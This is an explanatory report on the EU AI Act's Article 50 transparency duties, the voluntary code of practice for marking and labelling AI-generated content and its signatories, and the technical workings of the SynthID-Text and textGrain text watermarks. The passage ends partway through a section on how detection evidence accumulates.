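# How frontier AI developers comply with EU transparency rules, and whether voluntary commitments can replace legal duties

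## The EU transparency duties and whom they bind

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 50 addresses the risk that people will mistake a machine for a person, or mistake machine-made text, pictures, audio or video for human work or a record of real events. It requires companies that offer or use certain AI systems to disclose that a machine is involved, sometimes directly to people and sometimes in a form that only software can read. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a delay for some older systems that ended on 2 December 2026.

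Most of the largest Western AI developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet part of Article 50 and have published their own accounts of what they do. How much those accounts prove, and whether voluntary commitments could replace the law, depends first on what the law requires of each company.

Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in or on AI output, while labelling means giving people a notice they can see or hear. A watermark is a mark inside the content, such as a statistical pattern in a model's word choices or in the pixels of an image. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin that travels with the file and carries a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering detectable. A detector is software that tests whether content carries a particular provider's mark, rather than guessing from style whether a machine wrote a text.

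### Who counts as a provider, and of what

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

The difference between a model and a system matters just as much. A model is the trained component that turns a prompt into text or an image. A system is the product built around the model that a person can open and use. The legal definition of a system, which Springlex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* reproduces, is broader and covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

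Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm buys access, uses the model to build a travel chatbot, and sells the chatbot under its own brand. A travel magazine then uses the chatbot to draft articles. The developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the magazine is a deployer. The software firm must mark the chatbot's output. If the developer also runs its own chatbot, it is the provider of that system too and has the same duty.

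The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains this allocation in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate documentation duties. The Commission only encourages model developers to build marking into their models, to help downstream firms. Those firms may rely on a mark applied by the model developer or a third party if it meets the legal standard, but they remain responsible for showing that it does.

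The firm with the duty to mark text may not have the means to watermark it. Text watermarks are usually added while the model is generating the text, and a firm that receives finished text over the internet has no access to that step. It can instead attach metadata to a file, process the text again afterwards, or choose a supplier that already marks its output. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) advises deployers to ask providers about their marking arrangements. The software firm in the example has even more reason to ask the model developer.

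Open-source release does not much change who has these duties. The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. If a developer publishes only a model, without making it part of a system, the article's marking duty falls on whoever turns that model into a product, not on the developer.

The European Commission works through a number of borderline cases:

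- A company that builds a chatbot for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. If it also makes deepfakes with its own system, it is a provider and a deployer at once.
- A company that retrains someone else's generative system and offers the result under its own brand becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the old one.
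- A business that commissions an advertisement, and leaves it to the agency whether and how to use AI, is not a deployer.
- Employees who work under their employer's instructions are not deployers either. The employer is.
- Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI content have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

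A provider based outside the EU still has to comply if it offers its system in the EU. It also has to comply if people use the system's output there, unless that use was incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

The duty to label deepfakes does not cover private use, however. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that a person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional and must do so. In both cases, the provider of the tool must still add a machine-readable mark to the file. For much of what circulates online, that mark is therefore the only disclosure that Article 50 guarantees.

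### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a genuine two-way exchange, which covers chatbots, voice assistants, companions and many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating). The duty does not cover spam filters or recommendation feeds. It also does not cover an AI tool that helps a customer-service worker write replies, because the customer is still talking to a human.

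No notice is needed when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not, even though most people know such chatbots exist. The other exception covers systems authorised by law for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. It does not apply when the public uses the system to report offences, so a police chatbot that takes complaints must tell people that it is an AI system.

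One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". The Commission also expects reminders from AI companions, systems that give financial or health advice, and systems that vulnerable people use. It expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which goes further than the wording of Article 50(1).

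### Marking output so that software can recognise it

Most of the developers' public accounts concern Article 50(2). It requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". This standard also takes into account the limits of each type of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

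The European Commission gives each of the four words a meaning:

- Effective: the provider's solution can detect its own marks, and so lets people tell that provider's AI output from other content.
- Reliable: the solution does this accurately under normal conditions, across the variety of content that the system produces.
- Robust: it still does so after common alterations and after deliberate attacks.
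- Interoperable: marks and detectors work across different companies' systems, whichever technique each company chose.

The guidelines attach no numerical thresholds to these definitions, so there is no minimum detection rate (the share of marked items that a detector flags) or maximum false-positive rate (the share of unmarked items that it flags). A provider and a regulator could therefore agree on every definition and still disagree about whether a given watermark passes.

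The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small company cannot use its own lack of skill or money as an excuse, although the general cost of a technique does count. Providers do not have to use methods that are not yet available. "State of the art" means what practitioners accept as good practice, not the newest experimental research, and providers have to keep up as that practice changes. The feasibility limit will presumably matter most for text, where there is much less room to hide a signal than in a picture.

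The European Commission treats Article 50(2) as two linked duties, to mark content and to provide a way to detect the marks. Detectors must be available to people who may come across the content, and must give results that people can read. Providers should use publicly available industry-standard detection where it exists, ideally running on the user's own device. Until such standards exist for watermarks, a provider may use its own detector, a shared one or a third party's, as long as it works with those of other providers.

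The marking duty does not cover a good deal of AI output. The Commission leaves out source code, including comments, which is a large exclusion for companies that sell coding tools. It also leaves out very short outputs such as single words and image captions, messages that pass only between machines, the intermediate reasoning of AI agents, and intermediate material in film, game or industrial production, though the finished film or game still needs to be marked.

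Then there are the exceptions in the Act itself. Providers need not mark output where the system only performs an assistive function for standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The third exception, again, is for criminal investigations that the law authorises. The European Commission illustrates the line between editing and generation with a long list of examples, among them these:

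| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots from a photo | Removing a person from a photo so that its meaning changes |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing the colour of someone's skin |
| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a specific person's voice realistically |

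Some of these exceptions are surprising. Machine translation, for example, counts as a minor alteration even though a model may have chosen every word. The exceptions also depend on what the system does each time, not on the product as a whole. A chatbot's provider does not have to mark a letter that the chatbot only corrects, but does have to mark one it writes from scratch. The provider must therefore tell the two apart automatically or mark both. Marking both looks simpler, though the guidelines do not require it.

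The Commission relaxes the marking duty in some cases that Article 50(2) does not list as exceptions. Strictly technical output needs no mark if safeguards keep it within a defined group of professionals inside the companies concerned. Real-time content that nobody records, such as scenes in a video game, also needs no mark if marking is not feasible and the players know that AI is being used. Metadata alone may be enough for a closed device like a car's navigation system. The Commission justifies the exemption for internal business output on grounds of proportionality, and a court might accept this, but a company that uses the exemption is relying on the Commission's view of the law rather than on the text.

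### Emotion recognition, deepfakes and public-interest text

The next two paragraphs of Article 50 bind deployers. Under Article 50(3), anyone who uses an emotion recognition system, or a system that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it that the system is running. The European Commission would accept a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where a system estimates visitors' ages from their faces. The notice need not explain why the system is used, though data protection law may separately require that. Uses that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. Complying with Article 50(3) does not make a use lawful, and the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools even if people are notified.

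Article 50(4) contains two labelling duties. One requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, animal, thing, place or event, and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Intent is irrelevant, so an advertiser who makes a product look better than it is may have made a deepfake even without meaning to deceive anyone.

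The label must be visible or audible without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's watermark alone. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil the work but is still required.

The other labelling duty concerns text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is necessary if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception may cover more text than the duty does. The Commission tries to keep the review from becoming a formality. It must deal with substance and include at least fact-checking, and any substantive AI edit after sign-off cancels the exception. A newspaper with a working editorial desk can still publish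 AI-written articles without a label. In the travel example, the magazine's ordinary holiday pieces may not concern the public interest, but an unreviewed AI article about a public health risk at a resort would need a label. A news summary that a chatbot gives to a single user would not, since nobody has published it.

Article 50(4) also exempts uses that the law authorises for criminal investigations, as elsewhere in the article. Article 50(5) sets out how to disclose the information under all four duties. People must receive it clearly and distinguishably, in line with applicable accessibility rules, and no later than their first interaction or exposure. This deadline applies to each new person, not just the first viewer. The wording suits machine-readable marks poorly, because nobody perceives a watermark when they see a picture. The European Commission therefore treats exposure as occurring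 when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. This reading is workable, but only people who check the content receive the information.

Article 50(7) provides for codes of practice on marking and labelling and is the legal basis for the voluntary transparency code that the developers signed.

### The dates

Article 50 became applicable on 2 August 2026, with no general exemption for systems already on the market. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed one duty for some of them. It added a paragraph to Article 111 of the AI Act giving providers of generative systems placed on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on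 24 July and would take effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

The grace period covered only marking and detection. A chatbot that had been on sale since 2024 had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, but its provider had until 2 December to start marking the text it produced. A generative system launched on or after 2 August had to mark its output from the first day. The guidelines give no rule for a chatbot that was on the market in July and received a new underlying model in September. This gap has mattered little since 2 December, when the marking duty began to apply to older systems too.

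The European Commission does not expect anyone to go back and mark or label material from before 2 August 2026. However, text on matters of public interest needs a label if the deployer generated it before that date and published it afterwards, unless the editorial exception applies.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

Much of the detail above comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act with final authority. The guidelines are still likely to have considerable influence in practice, because the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce Article 50 and can impose fines. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, another law firm's commentary, makes the same point about their intended effect on national regulators.

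The Commission published the English text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but it had approved only the content of a draft. The covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and, as of its 5 November update, offers the other language versions, but gives no separate date for formal adoption. When the Article 50 duties began to apply on 2 August, the Commission's interpretation of them had been available in English for thirteen days but was not yet formally in effect.

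## What signing the code of practice commits a company to

Most of the largest Western developers signed the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the transparency code). The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting, and six independent experts wrote the text. More than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments contributed, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The first draft came out in December 2025, the second in March 2026 and the final text on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice on marking* (2026). That left companies less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply.

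The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. A company can sign either or both, but it cannot sign up to only some of the commitments within a section, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that a signatory must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems, monitor only the mandatory measures.

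### Which marks each type of content needs

According to the provider section, no single marking technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable) for most content. As long as that remains true, signatories must apply both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The watermark is partly a backup in case the metadata is lost.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
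|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required above 200 tokens |
| Free-form text above 200 tokens, such as a long chatbot answer | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text below 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Mainly instructive output that cannot leave a closed physical product | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

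The metadata only has to include a record of whether AI generated or manipulated the content, a signature and, if the system has a clock, a time stamp. Naming the company, the system or the model version is optional. The code does not prescribe a metadata format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA, also known as Content Credentials, is an open standard for signed metadata that records how a file was made.

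The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from marking. A token is a word or part of a word, and *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts 200 tokens at about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose that length because current techniques can watermark text that short with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The exemption appears to be wider than the one in the Commission's guidelines, whose examples of very short output are single words and image captions. A signatory that leaves a 100-word chatbot answer unmarked is following the code, but would have to defend the choice in law by arguing that marking is not technically feasible.

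The boundary between free-form text and text in a file is also less clear than it appears in the table. The glossary describes an HTML file as a container that can hold metadata, but gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text. Chatbot answers are explicitly free-form. When an AI tool builds a whole web page, the page's text could arguably count as either.

Signatories can replace the two layers with another technique, or a single one, if they prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. They may also log the text their system produces, or keep fingerprints of its images and audio (compact descriptions that let software recognise a copy), but neither method is sufficient alone. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's commentary, compares the drafts and shows that the first would have required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary".

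Signatories also promise to make best efforts to preserve the metadata on material that users feed into their systems. Their terms of use or documentation must prohibit people from tampering with metadata, although open-source developers only have to tell users that leaving it intact is good practice. Signatories may not sell or advertise tools designed to defeat the marks.

### What detectors must do, and for whom

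Signatories must also supply a detector for every marking technique they use. The detector can be a published specification that others implement, software or an online service. Signatories must give the general public access to it if the public may see the system's output.

Access to a signatory's detector is free, with one exception. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who submit very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups never pay and can submit any number of requests.

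Detectors of text watermarks can give misleading results, so signatories may restrict them to verified experts such as those just mentioned. Free-form text carries no other mark, so an ordinary reader may have no way to check a long chatbot answer. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that detectors must be available to people who may come across the content. The restriction must end once better detection becomes the state of the art, but Bontcheva and colleagues set no date.

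Under the same commitment, a detector must show whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must provide a signed copy of the result, with a time stamp and a digital fingerprint of the content tested. A newsroom could keep this copy as evidence. The company must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. If it replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. If the company closes down without providing a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

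Detectors that look for traces of AI in unmarked content are optional. The drafters judged that these detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

### How good the marks must be, and who tests them

The code gives more detail than the guidelines on how to measure the Act's four requirements, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

The code sets no metric for effectiveness, which depends on whether people can use the detector and understand its results. For reliability, signatories must measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, across different lengths, sizes and subjects. They must then repeat the measurements after ordinary alterations such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. These tests are especially demanding for text, where the alterations include paraphrasing a passage and translating it into another language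 and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto something else, but each company decides which attacks are plausible for its product.

These tests apply to a company's marks together rather than to each one. A mediocre image watermark might therefore pass because the metadata makes up for it, but free-form text has no second layer of marking.

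Interoperability is the only requirement with a deadline. IPTC describes the present situation for fact-checkers, who have to upload an image to each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

- a standard access method, through which shared software can send a query to the right detector and interpret the answer;
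- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories and open to others;
- another solution that achieves a comparable result.

Freshfields points out that the second draft made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for images, audio and video. The code now includes it only as one of these options. The February date is also later than the legal duty, since Article 50(2) already requires interoperability as far as it is technically feasible. The code in effect treats interoperability as not yet feasible for watermarks in August.

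Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they release a system and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use their own. They can choose whether to bring in independent experts. They must also train the staff responsible, correct substantiated shortcomings and keep an up-to-date document that describes "at a high-level" how they carry out each measure. A market surveillance authority can make a reasoned request for this document and for access to the marking and detection tools, and signatories must then provide them.

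Signatories don't have to publish any of this except information on how to access and integrate the detectors. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, listed public reporting as one of four areas of the second draft that needed strengthening. Under the final text, a signatory can meet all its commitments without publishing an error rate. Outsiders can run their own tests where the detector is open to them.

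The benchmarks may eventually come from a task force of signatories and other interested parties, whose work includes sharing good practice and advancing the technology. The AI Office would consult it before endorsing any common evaluation method. Involving the companies makes technical sense because they know their systems best, but it also gives them a say in the standard by which authorities will judge them. A separate task force for deployers is to promote and refine the code's EU icon for labelling AI content, and to work on an audio version. Joining either task force is optional. The Commission planned to launch both in September 2026, but its page for signatories, last updated on 18 November, still listed the launch as upcoming.

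### Help for firms that build on a model

The code offers limited help to firms that cannot watermark text themselves, such as the software firm behind the travel chatbot in the earlier example. It encourages, but does not require, model developers to build watermarking into their models, make it easy to integrate and provide a detector before the model goes on the market. Freshfields notes that earlier drafts went further on model-level marking.

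If the developer provides marks, a detector, test results and documentation, the software firm can use them instead of producing its own. The firm remains responsible if they are inadequate.

Model developers and suppliers of marking technology can also sign the provider section in those roles, even though Article 50(2) does not bind them. Their commitments then apply to the model or tool itself. However, the public list of signatories does not show in which role a company signed. A developer that signed only for its own chatbot could mark the chatbot's answers, sell unmarked text from the same model to other firms, and still comply with the code. A firm that buys text from a signatory therefore cannot assume that the text is marked.

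### The section for deployers

Section 2 covers the labelling of deepfakes and of published text on matters of public interest. Signatories use the free EU icon or an equivalent label built around the capital letters "AI", and place it where people notice it at once without clicking. Videos carry the label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio begins with a short spoken notice, or with another recognisable sound if the deployer explains that sound to the public. Artistic and satirical works may put the label somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits or an exhibition leaflet. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures to use the editorial exception. Other signatories that use it must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe how they organise the review, but need not record the review of each article.

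### What a signature changes in law

Article 50 binds every provider and deployer within its scope, whether or not they sign. Signing changes how a company can prove that it complies. A senior executive signs a form to signal the company's "intent to adhere", in the words of the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The form does not certify that anyone has inspected the company's marks on AI-generated content.

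The code gained its legal value when the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. The Commission issued its favourable opinion on 8 July 2026, and the Board reached the same conclusion a day later. Signatures submitted earlier were conditional on this result. Providers and deployers can now rely on the code to show any national supervisory authority in the EU that they meet the marking and labelling duties. The Commission can also give a code general validity in the EU by approving it through an implementing act, which is legally binding, but an opinion does not have that effect.

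The European Commission says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. Authorities may also treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set fines, according to a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Companies that have not signed must explain and document how their own measures satisfy the law. The Commission warns that they may have to compare those measures with the code's in a gap analysis, and may receive more requests for information. So authorities are likely to judge even these companies against the code.

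Adhering to the code still gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard can. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a product follows one, authorities must treat it as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides this "presumption of conformity" for high-risk systems and general-purpose models but does not mention Article 50.

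The transparency code creates no such presumption. Its opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), an alert from the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, stresses that authorities still decide each case on its circumstances. An authority could find that a company kept every commitment and still broke the law, for instance because its text watermark hardly ever works. But an authority that concentrates on adherence may not look much further once it has confirmed it, which would protect a signatory about as well as the presumption would.

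The consequences of breaking the code are less clear. It contains no fines and no procedure for expelling a signatory, so any penalty has to come from the AI Act. For example, a signatory might miss the deadline of 2 February 2027 for interoperable detectors. According to the code, a company must carry out the mandatory measures "to be compliant with Article 50(2) and (5)", which suggests that missing the deadline would itself break the law. But the European Commission says that the code imposes no obligations beyond the Act, and the Act does not contain that date.

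More plausibly, the company can no longer rely on the code to prove compliance on this point and has to show by other means that its detector is as interoperable as the technology allows. Otherwise it would be in breach for doing something that a competitor that never signed may lawfully do. Having signed could still count against it, because it will struggle to argue that a measure it accepted, and that other signatories have carried out, was not feasible.

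A company can leave the code simply by sending the AI Office a letter from an executive of the same rank as the one who signed. Its duties under Article 50 would continue, but it would lose the advantages of signing and have to justify its marking like any other non-signatory. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and companies that dislike a revised version could leave in the same way.

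### Who has signed

The European Commission's (2026) signatory list, updated on 18 November, contains 266 organisations, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section has 103 signatories and the deployer section 219, so 56 organisations have signed both.

The provider section lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also includes the language model developers Cohere and Aleph Alpha, the image generator developer Black Forest Labs, and the AI video company Synthesia. Reinisch (2026) announced Meta's decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* and presented it as a continuation of the labelling policy the company introduced in February 2024.

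None of the six largest developers named above has signed the deployer section, though Black Forest Labs has. The six mainly provide AI systems, but they are also deployers whenever they use AI in their own publicity. If one of them makes a realistic AI-generated advertisement that qualifies as a deepfake, it has to label it and cannot cite a signature as evidence that it does so properly. The deployer section's signatories include news sites, advertising agencies, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The total of 219 entries slightly overstates how widely the section has been adopted, because 14 of them are local offices that trade under two agency names, McCann and Universal Media.

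Several prominent companies are missing from both sections, including Amazon, Apple, the image generator Midjourney, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. The absence of Adobe, Stability AI and the voice generator ElevenLabs is more surprising because their products mainly create or edit media.

A company missing from the list may still be complying with the law. The Commission states expressly that not signing does not in itself count as non-compliance, and a non-signatory may use the same watermarks and metadata as signatories. The company may also have signed after 18 November, since the code remains open for signature.

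## How text watermarks work and when they can be detected

Plain text cannot hold signed metadata, so a detector can recognise a copied chatbot answer only by its watermark. The watermark is a statistical pattern, which can be detected only if the text is long enough and the model had enough choice of words when writing it.

### Choosing a token with a key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which continues with "overcast" 55% of the time and otherwise with "grey" or something else. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different wording each time.

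The draw needs random numbers, which a watermarking system calculates from a secret key and the last few tokens. It uses a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. The flips look fair, but anyone who knows the number can replay them. An ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 flips only about once in 4,000 tries, so a match is good evidence that the secret number produced the run.

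A text detector does the same kind of replay. It recalculates the numbers from the key and the text, then checks whether the tokens match them more often than expected by chance. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. Anyone without the key cannot do this calculation and has to look for a watermark indirectly.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he worked out a scheme of this type in autumn 2022. In its basic form, the key completely determines each choice. This gives the strongest signal, but Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextSeal2* that the model then always continues the same context in the same way. A user who asks for a second version of a poem would get the first one again.

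Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a different method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, the software uses a key to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list, then raises the probabilities of the green tokens. A detector only has to count the green tokens. The drawback is that the text is no longer sampled from the model's original probabilities.

SynthID-Text and textGrain, the two schemes described below, avoid this bias. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. Researchers call such schemes distortion-free. But any given text is generated with a particular key, so this guarantee does not settle the dispute over whether marked text reads worse.

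### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which runs in Gemini. Anthropic bases Claude's text watermark on SynthID-Text, according to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026).

The software draws several candidates for the next token instead of one, using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token a score of 0 or 1, as if by a coin flip. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with new scores each round until one candidate is left.

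Suppose the four candidates after "cold and" are "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "overcast" again. In the first round, "grey" and "windy" score 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so "grey" and "windy" advance. In the second round, "windy" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, so the model writes "windy". "Overcast" might have won under another key. A detector with the right key later finds that "windy" scored 1 in both rounds. The scores for a single word are very weak evidence of a watermark, but the evidence adds up over a few hundred words.

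The arithmetic of a single round between two candidates shows where the signal comes from. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose, and its score is 1 half the time. If they produce different tokens, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four, and that one wins. The average score of the chosen token is therefore

0.5 + 0.25 × (the probability that two draws differ).

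With two equally likely tokens, two draws differ half the time and the average is 0.625. When one token has a 99% probability, the draws differ about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505, almost the same as in unmarked text. More rounds extract more signal from the same choice, but they can't help if every candidate is the same token.

The scheme is distortion-free because the scores don't depend on which words the model rates as more likely. Over all keys, each of two candidates therefore wins equally often, as if the software had picked one at random.

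### The entropy budget in textGrain

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. A choice among eight equally likely words has three bits, and a choice in which one word has a 99% probability has only about 0.08. Any watermark that uses a key to decide part of the choice removes some of this uncertainty, because anyone who holds the key can predict the next word a little better.

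OpenAI's textGrain, which the company announced on 5 October 2026, lets the operator set this loss through an entropy budget, the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. The textGrain paper's lead author, Xiang Li, explains the idea in *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper China Science Daily. Suppose a model would complete a sentence about the weather with "warm" or "cold", each half the time. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, but anyone who knows the key can tell which word it made more likely.

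When the key shifts a 50/50 choice to 70/30, the entropy of the choice falls from one bit to about 0.88, a reduction of 12%. If the reduction were capped at 12%, the key could shift the odds to 70/30 but no further. The remaining entropy is still truly random, so a model with this watermark can answer the same question in different ways.

With a whole vocabulary the procedure has more steps. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set it out formally:

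1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into a number of blocks.
2. They also fill a table with random-looking values, one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
3. The software shifts probability in each column towards the blocks with high values there. It makes the shift as effective as possible under two limits: each block must keep its original probability on average across the columns, and the key must not remove more entropy than the budget allows.
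4. The key selects a column. The software then draws a block using that column's probabilities, and a token within the block using the model's own, both with fresh random numbers.

The detector rebuilds the blocks and the table, then looks up the value for each token's block. It converts each value into a score, with rarer values scoring higher, and adds up the scores over the whole text. Watermarked text tends to have more high scores.

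The budget also limits how much evidence a detector can gather. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token, on average, than the entropy it removes. Each 70/30 choice yields about 0.12 bits, so it would take around 56 such choices, on average, to reach evidence of 100 to 1 that the text carries the mark. With the same budget, it would take nearly 700 choices if one token had a 99% probability at every step.

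### Text that leaves little to choose

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the problem using the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. In both, the first few tokens largely determine the rest, so a watermark can't change much without introducing a mistake. A person and a machine would also write the same thing, so the text contains hardly any information about its origin.

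Code is full of low-entropy passages, because a program has to follow a strict grammar and reuse the names it has already defined. A mathematical derivation leaves some freedom in the sentences between the formulas, but little in the formulas themselves. Short factual answers have both low entropy and few tokens. In another of Every's examples, the next token after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called" almost certainly begins "Principia". *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous line and calls watermarking the answer meaningless.

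The Commission's guidelines exclude source code and single-word outputs from the marking duty, which removes some of the hardest cases for watermarking. They do not exclude mathematics, and a chatbot's answer to a factual question can easily exceed the transparency code's 200-token threshold.

Low entropy may also affect some schemes more than others. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compare textGrain with Aaronson's scheme as a text of *n* tokens grows longer. In their comparison, editing shrinks the share of tokens that still carry the mark in proportion to *n*^(−*p*), and the model's freedom (one minus the probability of its most likely token) shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*q*). Aaronson's scheme remains detectable as long as 2*p* + *q* is below 1, but textGrain only as long as *p* + *q* is below ½. Without editing, Aaronson's scheme remains detectable even if freedom shrinks almost as fast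 as 1/*n*, while textGrain requires it to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*. They attribute the difference to the fixed number of columns in the table rather than to the budget, because they construct another scheme with the same entropy loss that is detectable where textGrain is not. These results apply in the limit of very long texts, however, and it's not obvious how much they matter for a 300-word answer.

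*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that counting entropy token by token underestimates how much freedom there is in low-entropy text. Even when there is no choice about the next word, there may have been a choice about how to phrase the whole sentence. A watermark that worked on whole sequences could use this freedom, but SynthID-Text and textGrain both work token by token.

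### Adding up the evidence

Real detectors use finer scores, but a simplified score can show how the length of a text affects detection. Suppose each token scores 0 or 1, and the average is 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.6 in marked text. A single tournament round would produce the 0.6 average if the model typically chose between two words with probabilities of about 72% and 28%.

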